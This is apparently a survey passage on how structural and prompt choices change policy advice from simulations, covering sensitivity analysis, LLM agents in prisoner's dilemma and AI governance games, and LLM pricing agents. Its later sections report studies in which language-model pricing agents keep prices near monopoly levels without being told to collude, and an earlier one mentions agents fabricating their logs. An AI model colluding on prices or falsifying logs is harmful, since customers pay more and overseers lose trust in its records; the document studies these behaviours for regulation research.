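| Who revises | What happens | Average payoff per team |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | They swap strategies forever | 2.25 |
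| The safe team first | Both stay unsafe | 2.25 |
| The unsafe team first | Both stay safe | 5 |

If enforcing a safety rule took 1 from each team, each would be left with 4, so the safety rule would rank first in the first two cases and second in the third. Changing the update rule, which determines how agents revise their strategies, can also reverse the advice, as it did in the earlier example with ten teams.

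Analysts can test structural choices together by running every combination of them, which is called a factorial design. Three choices with two options each require eight versions of the model. *Sensitivity analysis* (2016) proposes first listing all of an agent-based model's elements and then using a factorial design.

Sensitivity analysis is harder when some inputs exist only under certain choices. The number of neighbours per team, for example, has no meaning in a model without a network. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a farming simulation, where the date and dose of a third fertiliser treatment matter only if the farmer applies three. Researchers often give inactive inputs default values, but this can hide the influence of the choice that made them inactive. Pianet and colleagues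 instead record which inputs are active in each run and correct for some being active less often than others.

The Ebola study suggests that model structure can matter more for policy advice than disputed quantities do. Reducing funeral transmission ranked first in every model that represented neither hospitals nor funerals separately, while reducing community transmission ranked first in six of the eight models that represented both. Li and colleagues calculated that learning which model was right before acting would reduce cases by 11 percent on average. Learning only the right structure would achieve 82 percent of that reduction, compared with 12 percent for learning only roughly how large the epidemic would be. They add that part of the difference between structures may come from how they chose to represent a measure in models that lacked the relevant group.

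### Surrogates for slow simulations

Complex simulations can take too long to run for all but the simplest of these methods. Researchers then train a surrogate, a statistical model that is fitted to a limited number of runs and predicts the results of other runs almost instantly. They can calculate Sobol indices from the surrogate's predictions instead of running the simulation thousands of times.

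Saves and colleagues trained a neural network on 13,000 runs of their fox simulation, 20 for each of 650 combinations of inputs. The network predicted the outcome correctly 80.1 percent of the time. Even a perfect surrogate would have been correct only 89.6 percent of the time, because the same inputs can lead to different outcomes by chance.

Most of the network's mistakes were near the boundary between both species surviving and the foxes going extinct. This is a concern for policy work because policy rankings often change near such boundaries. A sensible precaution is to locate the boundary roughly with the surrogate and then run the original simulation there.

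Random noise can also distort the indices. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) reports that one variance-based method wrongly included this noise in the inputs' total effects. Repeating each combination of inputs and averaging the results reduces this problem but takes more computing time.

### Testing whether the best policy depends on conditions

Munson, Dey and Mak (2026), in *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems*, developed a statistical test for whether the best policy might depend on uncertain conditions. Let f(x, θ) be the result of policy x under conditions θ. If

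f(x, θ) = g₁(x) + g₂(θ)

then a change in conditions raises or lowers the result of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. The test checks whether the simulation fits this additive form:

1. Choose combinations of policies and conditions that are spread widely over the possible values, ten for each variable.
2. Run the simulation many times for each combination and average the results.
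3. Fit two flexible statistical models, called Gaussian processes, to the averages. One has the additive form, and the other also allows policies and conditions to interact.
4. Calculate Λ = 2(l₁ − l₀), where l₁ and l₀ are the log-likelihoods of the models with and without the interaction. A large Λ is evidence that the interaction is real.

Munson and colleagues applied the test to Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents harvest and trade sugar and spice, both of which they need to survive. In their version, sugar causes pollution. The policies were a tax on trading sugar, a tax on consuming it, and a ban on harvesting it where pollution exceeds a set limit. They tested one uncertain condition at a time, using 40 combinations with 150 runs each. Generating the data took almost 11.5 hours.

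The table shows Λ for each condition and objective. Values above about 9.5 are significant at the 5 percent level.

| Uncertain condition | Survival rate | Average welfare | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution rate | 186 | 2,136 | 90 |
| Highest consumption an agent may need | 746 | 1,236 | 107 |
| Lowest wealth an agent may start with | 7.1 | 1,718 | 0.6 |

Seven of the nine tests reject the additive form, so the best policy may change with the conditions, but these results do not establish that it does. In the race, for example, doubling the prize doubles the payoff difference between having a safety rule and not having one, so the payoffs are not additive. Yet the same policy ranks first whatever the prize. To find out whether the best policy changes, an analyst has to search for it under several conditions. Munson and colleagues searched for the best policies at only one pollution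 rate, 20 percent.

The best policy the search found depended on the objective. The policy that maximised average welfare taxed sugar consumption at 83 percent, while the one that maximised survival had no consumption tax. The policy that minimised inequality left only 1 percent of the agents alive, compared with 13 percent under the policy that maximised survival.

### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery is a way to search for the conditions under which a policy fails. An analyst runs the model with many combinations of uncertain inputs, marks the runs in which the policy does badly, and uses an algorithm to find simple rules that describe those runs. A good rule has high coverage (it includes most of the failures) and high density (most of the runs it includes are failures).

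Take a policy of not regulating the short race, and call it a failure when a costless safety rule would make the teams better off. With risks from 0 to 1 and speeds from 1 to 3, the policy fails in 37 percent of cases. Two simple rules describe these failures with different success:

| Conditions in the rule | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Risk between 0.4 and 0.8 | 75% | 69% |
| Risk between 1/3 and 2/3, speed up to 1.5 | 23% | 100% |

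The first rule would be a useful warning sign, because it includes most of the failures and a regulator could apply it without knowing the speed. The second rule is better evidence for intervening, because the policy fails in every case it includes. Coverage and density depend on the ranges the analyst sampled.

Saves and colleagues used a decision tree, which finds similar rules by splitting the runs at thresholds. When hunting zones covered more than about 31 percent of the grassland and the quota for bandicoots was above 18 percent, most runs ended with both species extinct. A wildlife agency would find these thresholds easier to use than a list of Sobol indices, because they show which combinations to avoid.

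### What a sweep of the inputs cannot find

Varying a model's inputs cannot reveal a strategy that the model lacks. In the marketplace example from the previous section, rule A ranks first when agents can only be honest or mildly evasive. It would still rank first if an analyst varied every payoff in that table by up to 5 percent in either direction, in any combination. But rule B ranks first once agents can also fabricate their logs.

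A sweep also cannot measure the importance of a mechanism that the model leaves out, such as the harm that a setback does to people outside the race. An analyst has to add the mechanism first.

Searching for strategies and sweeping the inputs work best together, because a strategy that does poorly under some conditions may do well under others. In the race experiment, the strategy that starts unsafe and then copies its rival is part of an equilibrium when the cap on risk is 60 percent, but not when it is 90 percent. An analyst who searched for new strategies only at 90 percent could miss it. Repeating the search at several points across the inputs' plausible range, especially near the boundaries where the policy ranking changes, makes this less likely.

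## Simulations run with language models

In the race models, researchers wrote down every strategy as a rule, but when a language model chooses the moves, its strategy isn't written down. A program sends the model a text describing its role, the rules and the earlier rounds, then reads the reply as a move. The model's replies to all possible texts amount to a strategy, but researchers observe only its replies to the texts sent during the simulation.

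Simulations usually show how an agent acts in only a small part of the situations it could face. Each round of a two-player prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so an agent could face 349,525 different situations in a ten-round match, counting each possible history of earlier rounds as one. Thirty matches reach at most 300 of them.

The strategy also depends on the model, the wording and layout of the prompt, the format of the record of past rounds, and the sampling settings, all of which look like technical details. A language model gives each possible next word a score z, and the software picks a word with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a sampling setting called the temperature. A model that cooperates 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 would cooperate 62 percent of the time at 0.8 and 79 percent at 0.3, two settings used in studies described below.

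Salinas and Morstatter found in 2024 that even an extra space at the end of a prompt could change a model's answer. In a simulation, one agent's answer becomes part of the next agent's prompt, so such changes can spread.

### One persona in three layouts

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured this fragility in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Axelrod's tournaments. Two copies of a model played each other 30 times under each condition. Both copies had the same persona, a short description of the character to play, with instructions to maximise their long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play and adjust their strategy to gain an advantage. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table.

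With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the prose. With DeepSeek V3.2, the difference was about 1 point. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up by the same researchers, reports nearly the same gaps. The changes in cooperation below are from that paper, in percentage points.

| Model | Prose to list | Prose to table | List to table |
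|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 | −1 | +74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 | −14 | +63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 | −36 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | −8 | −6 |

The list and the table contain the same four phrases, and the table adds only headings and row labels. Their results still differ by 74 points in GPT-5.2, so the small differences in wording between the prose and the list can't be the main cause. The layout that differs most from the other two is the list in GPT-5.2 but the prose in Gemini. A test that compared only prose with a list would have shown almost no effect in DeepSeek.

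These gaps are large enough to reverse advice. Suppose a regulator can enforce cooperation at a cost of 5 per agent per match, as in an earlier example, which leaves each agent with 25. For GPT-5.2, the reported figures imply:

| Layout of the persona | Cooperation | Payoff per match without enforcement | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 98% | About 30 | Leave the agents alone |
| Table | 97% | About 30 | Leave the agents alone |
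| List | 23% | About 15 | Enforce cooperation |

The program recorded a defection when it could not read a reply after one retry, which could exaggerate the differences between layouts. A layout that produced more unreadable replies would look less cooperative. The researchers logged these failures, so it is possible to check whether this happened.

The high cooperation is not an equilibrium either, because the prompt tells the agents that there are ten rounds, and each could gain about 2 points by defecting in the last one. The result shows what one model does with one prompt, and game theory gives no reason to expect the cooperation to last if the agents' owners can change the prompt.

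### How interaction enlarges a difference

A small difference between agents can grow when they respond to each other. For example, an agent might cooperate in the first round with a probability of 0.9 and then copy its partner's previous move. Over ten rounds, it cooperates on average 99 percent of the time with a partner that always cooperates, but only 90 percent of the time with a copy of itself, because the two keep copying each other's first-round defections.

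In the follow-up, Ye and colleagues compared the effect of switching from prose to the list when the model played against four fixed strategies (Tit for Tat, Always Cooperate, Always Defect and random moves) and when it played against a copy of itself.

| Model | Average change against fixed strategies | Change against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 points | 75 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 points | 78 points |
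| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 points | 36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 points | 1 point |

Interaction made the difference larger in three models and smaller in DeepSeek, so testing an agent alone does not reliably predict how a population of such agents will behave.

GPT-5.2 with the table is an extreme case. An agent facing Always Cooperate earns 3 per round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. In the first study, agents with the table earned 2.00 more per round than agents with the prose, so the table agents must have defected in nearly every round and the prose agents in almost none. Yet in the follow-up, two agents with the table cooperated with each other 97 percent of the time. They must usually have cooperated in the first round, before either had seen the other move. The partner's behaviour therefore can't explain the whole difference, and some detail of the prompts or a change between the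 two studies probably contributed.

### Changes of wording and changes of design

Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to a simulation's design from changes to its wording or format. A design change alters the simulated world, for example who can see whose posts, while a change of wording or format only presents the same world differently. An analyst whose conclusion depends on the design can state the conditions under which it holds, but if the conclusion depends on whether the description uses a bulleted list, the difference doesn't correspond to any condition in the real world.

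Some changes are hard to classify. The researchers also described the prisoner's dilemma in moral terms, as a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. This raised cooperation by 19 points in GPT-5.2 and made no significant difference in Claude or Gemini. The payoffs were the same, but the new wording added a moral judgement. In another version, the researchers described cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as riskier. That is misleading, since a cooperator can end up with 0 and a defector always gets at least 1. A model that changed its behaviour in response might have relied on the description.

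Payoff size is another borderline case, because multiplying every payoff by ten leaves all best responses unchanged but, in the copying models of earlier sections, has the same effect as making selection ten times stronger. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10, in English and Vietnamese. Cooperation varied with payoff size, and the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

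Ye and colleagues' second case is an echo chamber, in which people interact mostly with those who agree with them. A hundred agents spent 15 rounds on a simulated social network. Each had a fixed opinion on whether to regulate advanced AI and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The main outcome, stance assortativity, is 0 when agents interact across opinions as often as chance would predict and 1 when they interact only with agents who share their opinion.

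The design of the network affected the results. When Ye and colleagues started GPT-5.2 agents on networks with more links between like-minded agents, assortativity rose from 0.14 to 0.29, and the share of interactions within the same group rose from 46 percent to a majority of 54 percent. But in another test, networks with a similar level of initial clustering produced shares of 69 to 76 percent, so other details of the network must matter too.

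Rewriting the agents' profiles had at least as large an effect. In the follow-up, Ye and colleagues changed the profiles from bullet points to prose, and assortativity among GPT-5.2 agents fell by 0.19. The agents chose the same type of action 99.7 percent of the time, but they often replied to or reposted different people. Assortativity fell by 0.04 among Gemini agents and did not change significantly among Claude or DeepSeek agents.

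The two studies also disagree about design changes, although both used GPT-5.2:

| Change of design | Effect on assortativity, first study | Effect on assortativity, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Feed of 10 posts instead of 5 | 0.030, significant | 0.001, not significant |
| Agents active in 50% of rounds instead of 30% | Not significant | 0.068, significant |
| Memory of 4 rounds instead of 2 | Not significant | 0.009, not significant |

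The follow-up compared runs that started from the same random numbers. This made the test more sensitive, which may be why the effect of activity became significant, but it doesn't explain why the effect of feed length almost disappeared. Only the first study would have given a regulator a reason to limit the length of feeds.

### Software agents and stand-ins for people

The meaning of a sensitive result depends on what the simulated agents represent. If a company sells a purchasing agent built on GPT-5.2, the agent's instructions are part of the product, so a 75-point change in cooperation caused by a bulleted list is a finding about that product. A regulator might reasonably require companies to test agents with the exact prompts they use. The same applies to language models that set prices, which the next section covers.

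Forecasting a market of such agents also requires knowing which prompts their owners use and how agents with different prompts behave together. Ye and colleagues always gave both agents in a pair the same prompt layout, so the study doesn't show how mixed pairs would behave. If 70 percent of owners wrote their prompts as prose and 30 percent as lists, 42 percent of randomly matched pairs would be mixed. Treating each combination of model and prompt as a strategy in an empirical game would show how these pairs behave. It would also show which prompts earn the highest payoffs, and therefore which ones owners are likely to adopt.

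When a language model stands in for voters or patients, sensitivity to the prompt's layout is an error. Writing a persona in bullet points doesn't reflect anything about a real voter, so researchers can't determine the right layout by studying voters.

### Language models as users, developers and regulators

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play an AI governance game previously analysed with evolutionary dynamics. They hoped to learn both about AI regulation and about how AI systems might behave if organisations used them to help draft rules.

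The game has three agents. A user adopts or refuses an AI system, a developer makes the system safe or unsafe, and a regulator is strict or lenient. If the user adopts the system, the developer and the regulator each gain 4. The user gets 4 from a safe system and either 0.8 or −0.4 from an unsafe one. Making the system safe costs the developer 0.5, and a strict regulator fines the developer 1.5 if it is unsafe. Being strict costs the regulator 0.5 or 5, depending on the version of the game, and imposing a fine costs it another 0.5.

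If users know nothing about the regulator, the evolutionary model usually predicts that they adopt unsafe systems under a lenient regulator. In another version, users know the regulator's reputation and can choose to adopt only if it is strict. When regulation is cheap in this version, a strict regulator gets a payoff of at least 3 and a lenient one gets 0. The regulator therefore does better by being strict, and developers do better by being safe. The table shows the main results of single-round games in this version, played by three copies of either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral.

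| Cost of strict regulation | Evolutionary model | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Adoption, safe systems, strict regulators | Mostly the same | Refusal, unsafe systems, lenient regulators |
| 5 | Refusal, unsafe systems, lenient regulators | More trust and safety than without the information | Refusal, unsafe systems, lenient regulators |

Whether the results support publishing regulators' records therefore depends on how the players are modelled. Results from the evolutionary model support it if regulation is cheap, and those from GPT-4o support it whether regulation is cheap or expensive. Results from Mistral Large don't support it when regulation is cheap and give a reason against it when regulation is expensive, because in that case users trusted and developers and regulators behaved well when the regulators' reputation was unknown.

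Some of the departures left users with lower payoffs. If a user knows nothing about the regulator and an unsafe system still gives the user 0.8, adopting always earns at least 0.8, while refusing earns 0. Users played by GPT-4o nevertheless mostly refused when regulation was expensive. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the model's training data, which include reports of public distrust of AI, may have influenced its choices.

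Playing ten rounds changed the results again. Evolutionary models generally predict that repetition helps cooperation, but with GPT-4o, developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so. With Mistral Large, cooperation dipped and then recovered. Giving a single agent a one-sentence personality, such as a strict regulator or a cautious user, also changed the results. In the single-round game with a known reputation and cheap regulation, GPT-4o had favoured trust without personalities, but adding one led both models to refusal, unsafe systems and lenient regulators in most cases.

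A related study, *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), added commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators. In the evolutionary analysis, investigating developers leaves little need for strict regulation, and investigating regulators encourages them to be strict. Results from simulations with the same two language models matched the first prediction. But regulators mostly stayed lenient when commentators investigated them, and developers were less safe than predicted, which weakens the case for relying on the media to watch regulators.

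The prompt may have contributed to this result. To avoid loaded words, Balabanova and colleagues called every agent's choices Option A and Option B. The prompt's introduction describes a lenient regulator before a strict one, a fast developer before a cautious one, and a user who refuses before one who adopts. In the payoffs, however, Option A is the second behaviour in each pair, and the prompt never explains this. A model that matched Option A to the first description would have mixed up its two options. Rerunning the simulation with the descriptions in the opposite order would be an easy way to test for this.

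### Populations of strategies written by models

Language models can also write complete strategies in advance, as in the code-based searches described earlier. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used this approach to compare four models, following a 2025 study by Willis and colleagues. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma under each of three prompts. The default prompt used game-theory terms. The second disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. Under the third, the model criticised and rewrote its default strategies.

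Populations of 12 agents then evolved through a Moran process, in which a new copy of an agent, usually a successful one, repeatedly replaces an agent chosen at random. Each run started with four agents of each attitude and continued until all 12 had the same one. By chance alone, each attitude would win a third of the 500 runs. Cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents in the other two. Aggressive agents won between 2 and 27 percent of runs. When one move in ten went wrong, they won more often in every combination, up to 40 percent of the time.

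The prompt could matter more than the model. In populations that started with eight aggressive agents and no errors, aggressive agents took over in 12 percent of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6's default strategies and in 59 percent with its rewritten strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model best predicts the outcome, but the study's main significance test gives this limited support. Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from all three other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and those three did not differ significantly from each other.

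Zúñiga Bolívar also notes an apparent conflict with a later study by Willis and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of agents and found that newer models made outcomes worse for the group. Both findings can be true, because cooperative strategies can usually beat aggressive ones within each model even if newer models do worse than older ones. In Zúñiga Bolívar's own figures, newer models sometimes do better than older ones and sometimes worse. The table gives the frequency of aggressive takeovers with the default prompt and eight aggressive agents at the start.

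| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 36% | 12% |
| One move in ten goes wrong | 41% | 60% |

The newer model gives better results when every move goes as intended and worse results when some go wrong.

The number of agents could also contribute to the conflict. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the disguised prompt, an aggressive agent earns 1.29 against another aggressive agent and 1.80 against a cooperative one, while a cooperative agent earns 0.99 against an aggressive agent and 2.57 against another cooperative one. If only these two types compete, cooperative agents earn more once they make up about 28 percent of the population. Starting from 2 cooperative agents out of 12, a Moran process with these payoffs ends in full cooperation about 14 percent of the time. Starting from 100 out of 600, it does so less than 1 percent of the time, because chance rarely moves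 such a large population past the threshold. But a large population that starts above the threshold is more likely than a small one to become fully cooperative, so size alone can't explain why newer models would do worse.

How strategies spread may matter more. In Zúñiga Bolívar's simulation, an aggressive agent draws one of its 25 strategies at random for each match, so a very profitable strategy can't spread on its own. If 24 aggressive strategies earn 1 per round and one earns 4, aggressive agents average 1.12 and lose out to cooperative agents that earn 3. If agents copied individual strategies, as companies might, the profitable one would spread. More capable models would then be more dangerous if they were more likely to write such a strategy, even if most of their aggressive strategies were poor.

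### One sentence before each round

Deployed agents often exchange messages, which many simulations leave out. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested what happens when each agent sends a one-sentence message to the other before every round. The messages were not binding and did not affect the payoffs. The study covered four small models in four games, each presented in six contexts such as business or international relations, with 100 ten-round matches per condition.

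Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Messages made behaviour significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and context, and less steady in five. They also raised average payoffs in all four games, by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round.

Two models account for most of the average effect. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B and 74 points in Granite 3.3 8B, but by only 15 points in Gemma 2 9B and 8 points in Falcon 3 7B. Without messages, 92 percent of Qwen agents changed their action after every round. Neither randomness nor strategy explains this, because an agent that chose at random would switch at most half the time on average, and Qwen agents did the same in a game where one action always has the higher payoff.

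An average cooperation rate can hide constant alternation between cooperating and defecting. The rate is 50 percent both in a population where every agent alternates and in one where half the agents always cooperate and half always defect. Removing the agents that always defect would make the second population fully cooperative but leave the first unchanged, because it has no such agents. Lorè and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so larger models may not alternate constantly.

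### When the model is replaced

Language models change faster than most policies. Ye and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 for the echo chamber in their first study, published in May 2026, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in the October follow-up. The governance results come from GPT-4o and Mistral Large, and companies could replace both models before a law based on those results takes effect. Zúñiga Bolívar points out that the version behind a company's programming interface may also change over time, and the same code can then give different results.

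Comparisons between companies' models can also become outdated. Zúñiga Bolívar cites a study of older models in which Claude was the most cooperative and GPT the least, whereas GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four newer models. The older study used a different game, so newer training may not be the only reason for the change. Matching older models to their successors is also hard. Zúñiga Bolívar treats GPT-5.4 Mini as the successor to GPT-4o, although GPT-5.4 Mini is a reduced version and GPT-4o was a full-sized model.

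Researchers can limit the problem by publishing their prompts and code and running the same simulation on each new model. If a model's weights are downloadable, they can replicate a simulation exactly years later, but the result is little evidence of how the model's replacement would behave. For simulations of AI products, regulators could require companies to repeat the tests before a new version replaces the old one, much as they would for a change of prompt.

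When a simulation represents people, rerunning it with a different language model is a useful check. Residents of a flood zone don't respond differently to a warning because a company has released a new model, so if the simulated response changes, at least one version must be wrong. The size of the change indicates how large the error could be.

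## Pricing agents: one market model, opposite advice

Keppo et al. and Lee reach conflicting conclusions about whether diversity among pricing agents weakens collusion, although both use the market model that Emilio Calvano et al. used in 2020 to study pricing algorithms.

### The market and its benchmarks

In each round, all firms set their prices at the same time. Customers then choose one of the firms or buy nothing. The share of customers who choose firm i is

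qᵢ = e^((a − pᵢ)/μ) / ( Σⱼ e^((a − pⱼ)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) )

where pᵢ is the firm's price, a is the quality of the products, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how different the products seem to customers. The firm's profit is (pᵢ − c)qᵢ, where c is the cost per unit. Calvano and colleagues set a at 2, a₀ at 0, μ at 0.25 and c at 1, and the language-model studies below mostly keep these values.

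The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly price is what one owner of all the firms would charge. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives both for two firms. The same steps for n firms give

competitive price = c + μ / (1 − s)

monopoly price = c + μ / (1 − ns)

where s is each firm's share of customers at that price. With two firms, the prices are 1.47 and 1.92. With four, they are 1.33 and 2.05.

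The collusion index compares the firms' average profit π̄ with their profits at the competitive price (πᴺ) and the monopoly price (πᴹ):

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

The denominator is the monopoly rent, so the index is the share of that rent that the firms capture.

Researchers also measure collusion by price, which can give a different impression. If two firms both charge 1.80, their price is only 22 percent above the competitive level, but they capture 91 percent of the monopoly rent, because profit changes little near its peak. Once the price passes the monopoly level, further increases raise the price measure but lower the index. If four firms all charge 3.00, the price is 46 percent above the monopoly level, but so many customers buy nothing that the index falls to −40 percent.

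### Do Q-learners collude?

Calvano and colleagues gave each firm a Q-learner, a program that learns by trial and error. It keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation, such as each pair of prices charged in the previous round. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by picking one at random, less often over time. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one firm cut its price, the programs lowered theirs for a while and then returned to the high price, which looks like punishment for the cut.

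Other researchers doubted that high prices among such programs always reflect punishment, a dispute Lee summarises. Abada and Lambin, and den Boer and colleagues, showed that similar outcomes can arise because the programs explore too little. Suppose a program has undercut a high price only once, in a round when its rival happened to cut even further. It will underestimate the profit from undercutting, and it will never correct that estimate unless it undercuts again. With two firms and 15 possible prices, its table of estimates has 3,375 entries, so it needs many random choices to learn them all. Under the exploration setting that Keppo and colleagues report for their own Q-learners, a program would make only about 250 random choices.

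Banchio and Mantegazza traced high prices to the learning rule. A standard Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it just charged. Asker and colleagues found that prices can become competitive if a program also learns what other prices would have earned.

If too little exploration were the only reason the programs didn't undercut each other, firms might be expected to increase it, since a firm whose program discovered undercutting would profit. But if more exploration by one program also led the rival program to cut its price, both firms could earn less and might prefer to leave the settings alone.

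Prices depend heavily on which algorithm the sellers use. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning programs in a simpler market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include a program called UCB, which favours prices it has tried less often. When two copies of UCB competed, prices stayed close to the highest allowed.

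The cause of high prices affects which remedy would work. Hiding rivals' prices could make it harder for firms to punish a rival's price cut, because they have to notice the cut before they can respond. But it would do little if the pricing programs have stopped testing lower prices. In that case, a rule that made them keep testing might work better.

These programs also learn slowly, which limits their practical relevance. In the same experiment, pairs of programs that did not use their rival's price took a median of 600,000 rounds to reach competitive prices, or about 68 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour.

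### Language models in the same market

Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, and wrote plans for the next round. The prompt did not suggest collusion.

Two prompts asked pricing agents for the highest long-run profit. The first added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second added that a lower price usually increases sales volume. In 21 runs with each prompt, prices typically ended above the competitive level. The first prompt led to higher prices than the second and to near-monopoly profits. When two agents competed with different prompts, prices stayed above the competitive level and the agent with the second prompt earned more.

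To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Plans to avoid price wars therefore seem to contribute to high prices, but the effect is small compared with the gap between competitive and monopoly prices.

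The result also held for a newer model, GPT-5.2. With the first prompt, the average price was 1.79, and the firms captured about 43 percent of the monopoly rent.

### Unequal agents and more sellers

Keppo and colleagues asked whether agents would still collude if they differed from one another. They mostly used a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and ran each condition ten times. The prompt gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that profit in the next round counts 95 percent as much as profit now. Myopic agents had a discount factor of zero. In the condition with unequal data, only one agent could see its rival's past prices.

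The study compares every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two firms. But the competitive price falls as firms are added, so this comparison understates how far prices in larger markets exceed the competitive price. The last two columns below correct for this. The final column assumes that all firms charge the average price.

| Agents | Average price | Above competition, as published | Above the market's own competitive price | Share of monopoly rent |
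|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 91% |
| Two, unequal patience | 1.62 | 10% | 10% | 49% |
| Two, unequal data | 1.58 | 7% | 7% | 36% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 100% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 57% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 36% |

Collusion still weakens beyond three firms, but prices with five firms are not close to competitive levels. The corrected figure for five firms is probably still too low, because their prices never settled, and in such cases the study reports the lowest price in the last round instead of the average. The advice to encourage entry therefore still holds for markets that already have three firms, though going from two to three raised the price.

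Unsettled prices also affect the study's evidence on mixing algorithms. When a language model faced a Q-learner that was still learning, prices never stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds in a row, the study's test for convergence. Keppo and colleagues conclude that this pairing prevents sustained coordination. But the lower of the two final prices averaged 1.58, about the same as the average price with unequal data, where prices did converge. If the Q-learner restarted its exploration when it met the language model, it would still have picked about two random prices in the last 100 rounds, enough on their own to make most runs fail the test. A Q-learner that had stopped learning gives cleaner evidence because it made no random choices. Prices in that pairing did not converge either, and the lower one averaged 1.51.

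### Four models from four providers

Each of Lee's markets has four firms, and each firm's agent uses the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT or DeepSeek model, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee tested every market where all four firms use the same model, every market where two firms use one model and two use another, and the market where each firm uses a different model, running each market 20 times.

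When all four firms used the same model, they captured 79 percent of the monopoly rent with Claude, 72 percent with Gemini and 24 percent with DeepSeek. With GPT the figure was −15 percent because the firms priced too high, not because they competed. Their average price was 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and they lost so many customers that their profits fell.

Starting prices explain part of the difference. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, and both largely stopped adjusting after about 30 rounds. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, all the firms stayed at 3.00, and their written plans described this unprofitable price as a stable cooperative equilibrium. GPT kept adjusting its price slightly towards its rivals' prices. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

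In mixed markets, the model that keeps prices high does not profit the most. DeepSeek firms charged 1.79 on average when they shared a market with Gemini firms, which charged 1.85. The slightly lower price won DeepSeek firms more customers, and Gemini firms rarely retaliated. A regulator who looked for the most profitable firm would therefore pick out a DeepSeek firm, even though the Gemini firms were keeping prices high.

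### Real disagreements and differences in measurement

| | Fish and colleagues | Keppo and colleagues | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, later GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-R1 (32B), with checks on GPT-5-mini | Cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek |
| Reasoning | Written out by GPT-4, "high" setting for GPT-5.2 | Reasoning model | Off or minimal |
| Firms | 2 | 2 to 5 | 4 |
| Rounds | 300 | Up to 1,000, ending early if prices converge | 200 |
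| Past rounds shown | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Main measure | Prices and profits | Price above 1.47 | Share of monopoly rent |
| Differences between agents | Prompt, product quality | Patience, data, algorithm, model size | Provider |

Findings on diversity seem to conflict partly because they concern different kinds of diversity. Keppo and colleagues found that unequal patience, unequal data and a mix of algorithm types weaken collusion. But pairing a large DeepSeek model with a smaller one left prices 21 percent above the competitive level, almost the same as with two large ones. This agrees with Lee's finding that mixing language models does not by itself reduce collusion. According to Lee's summary, *Institutional AI* (2026) also found that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, in a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices.

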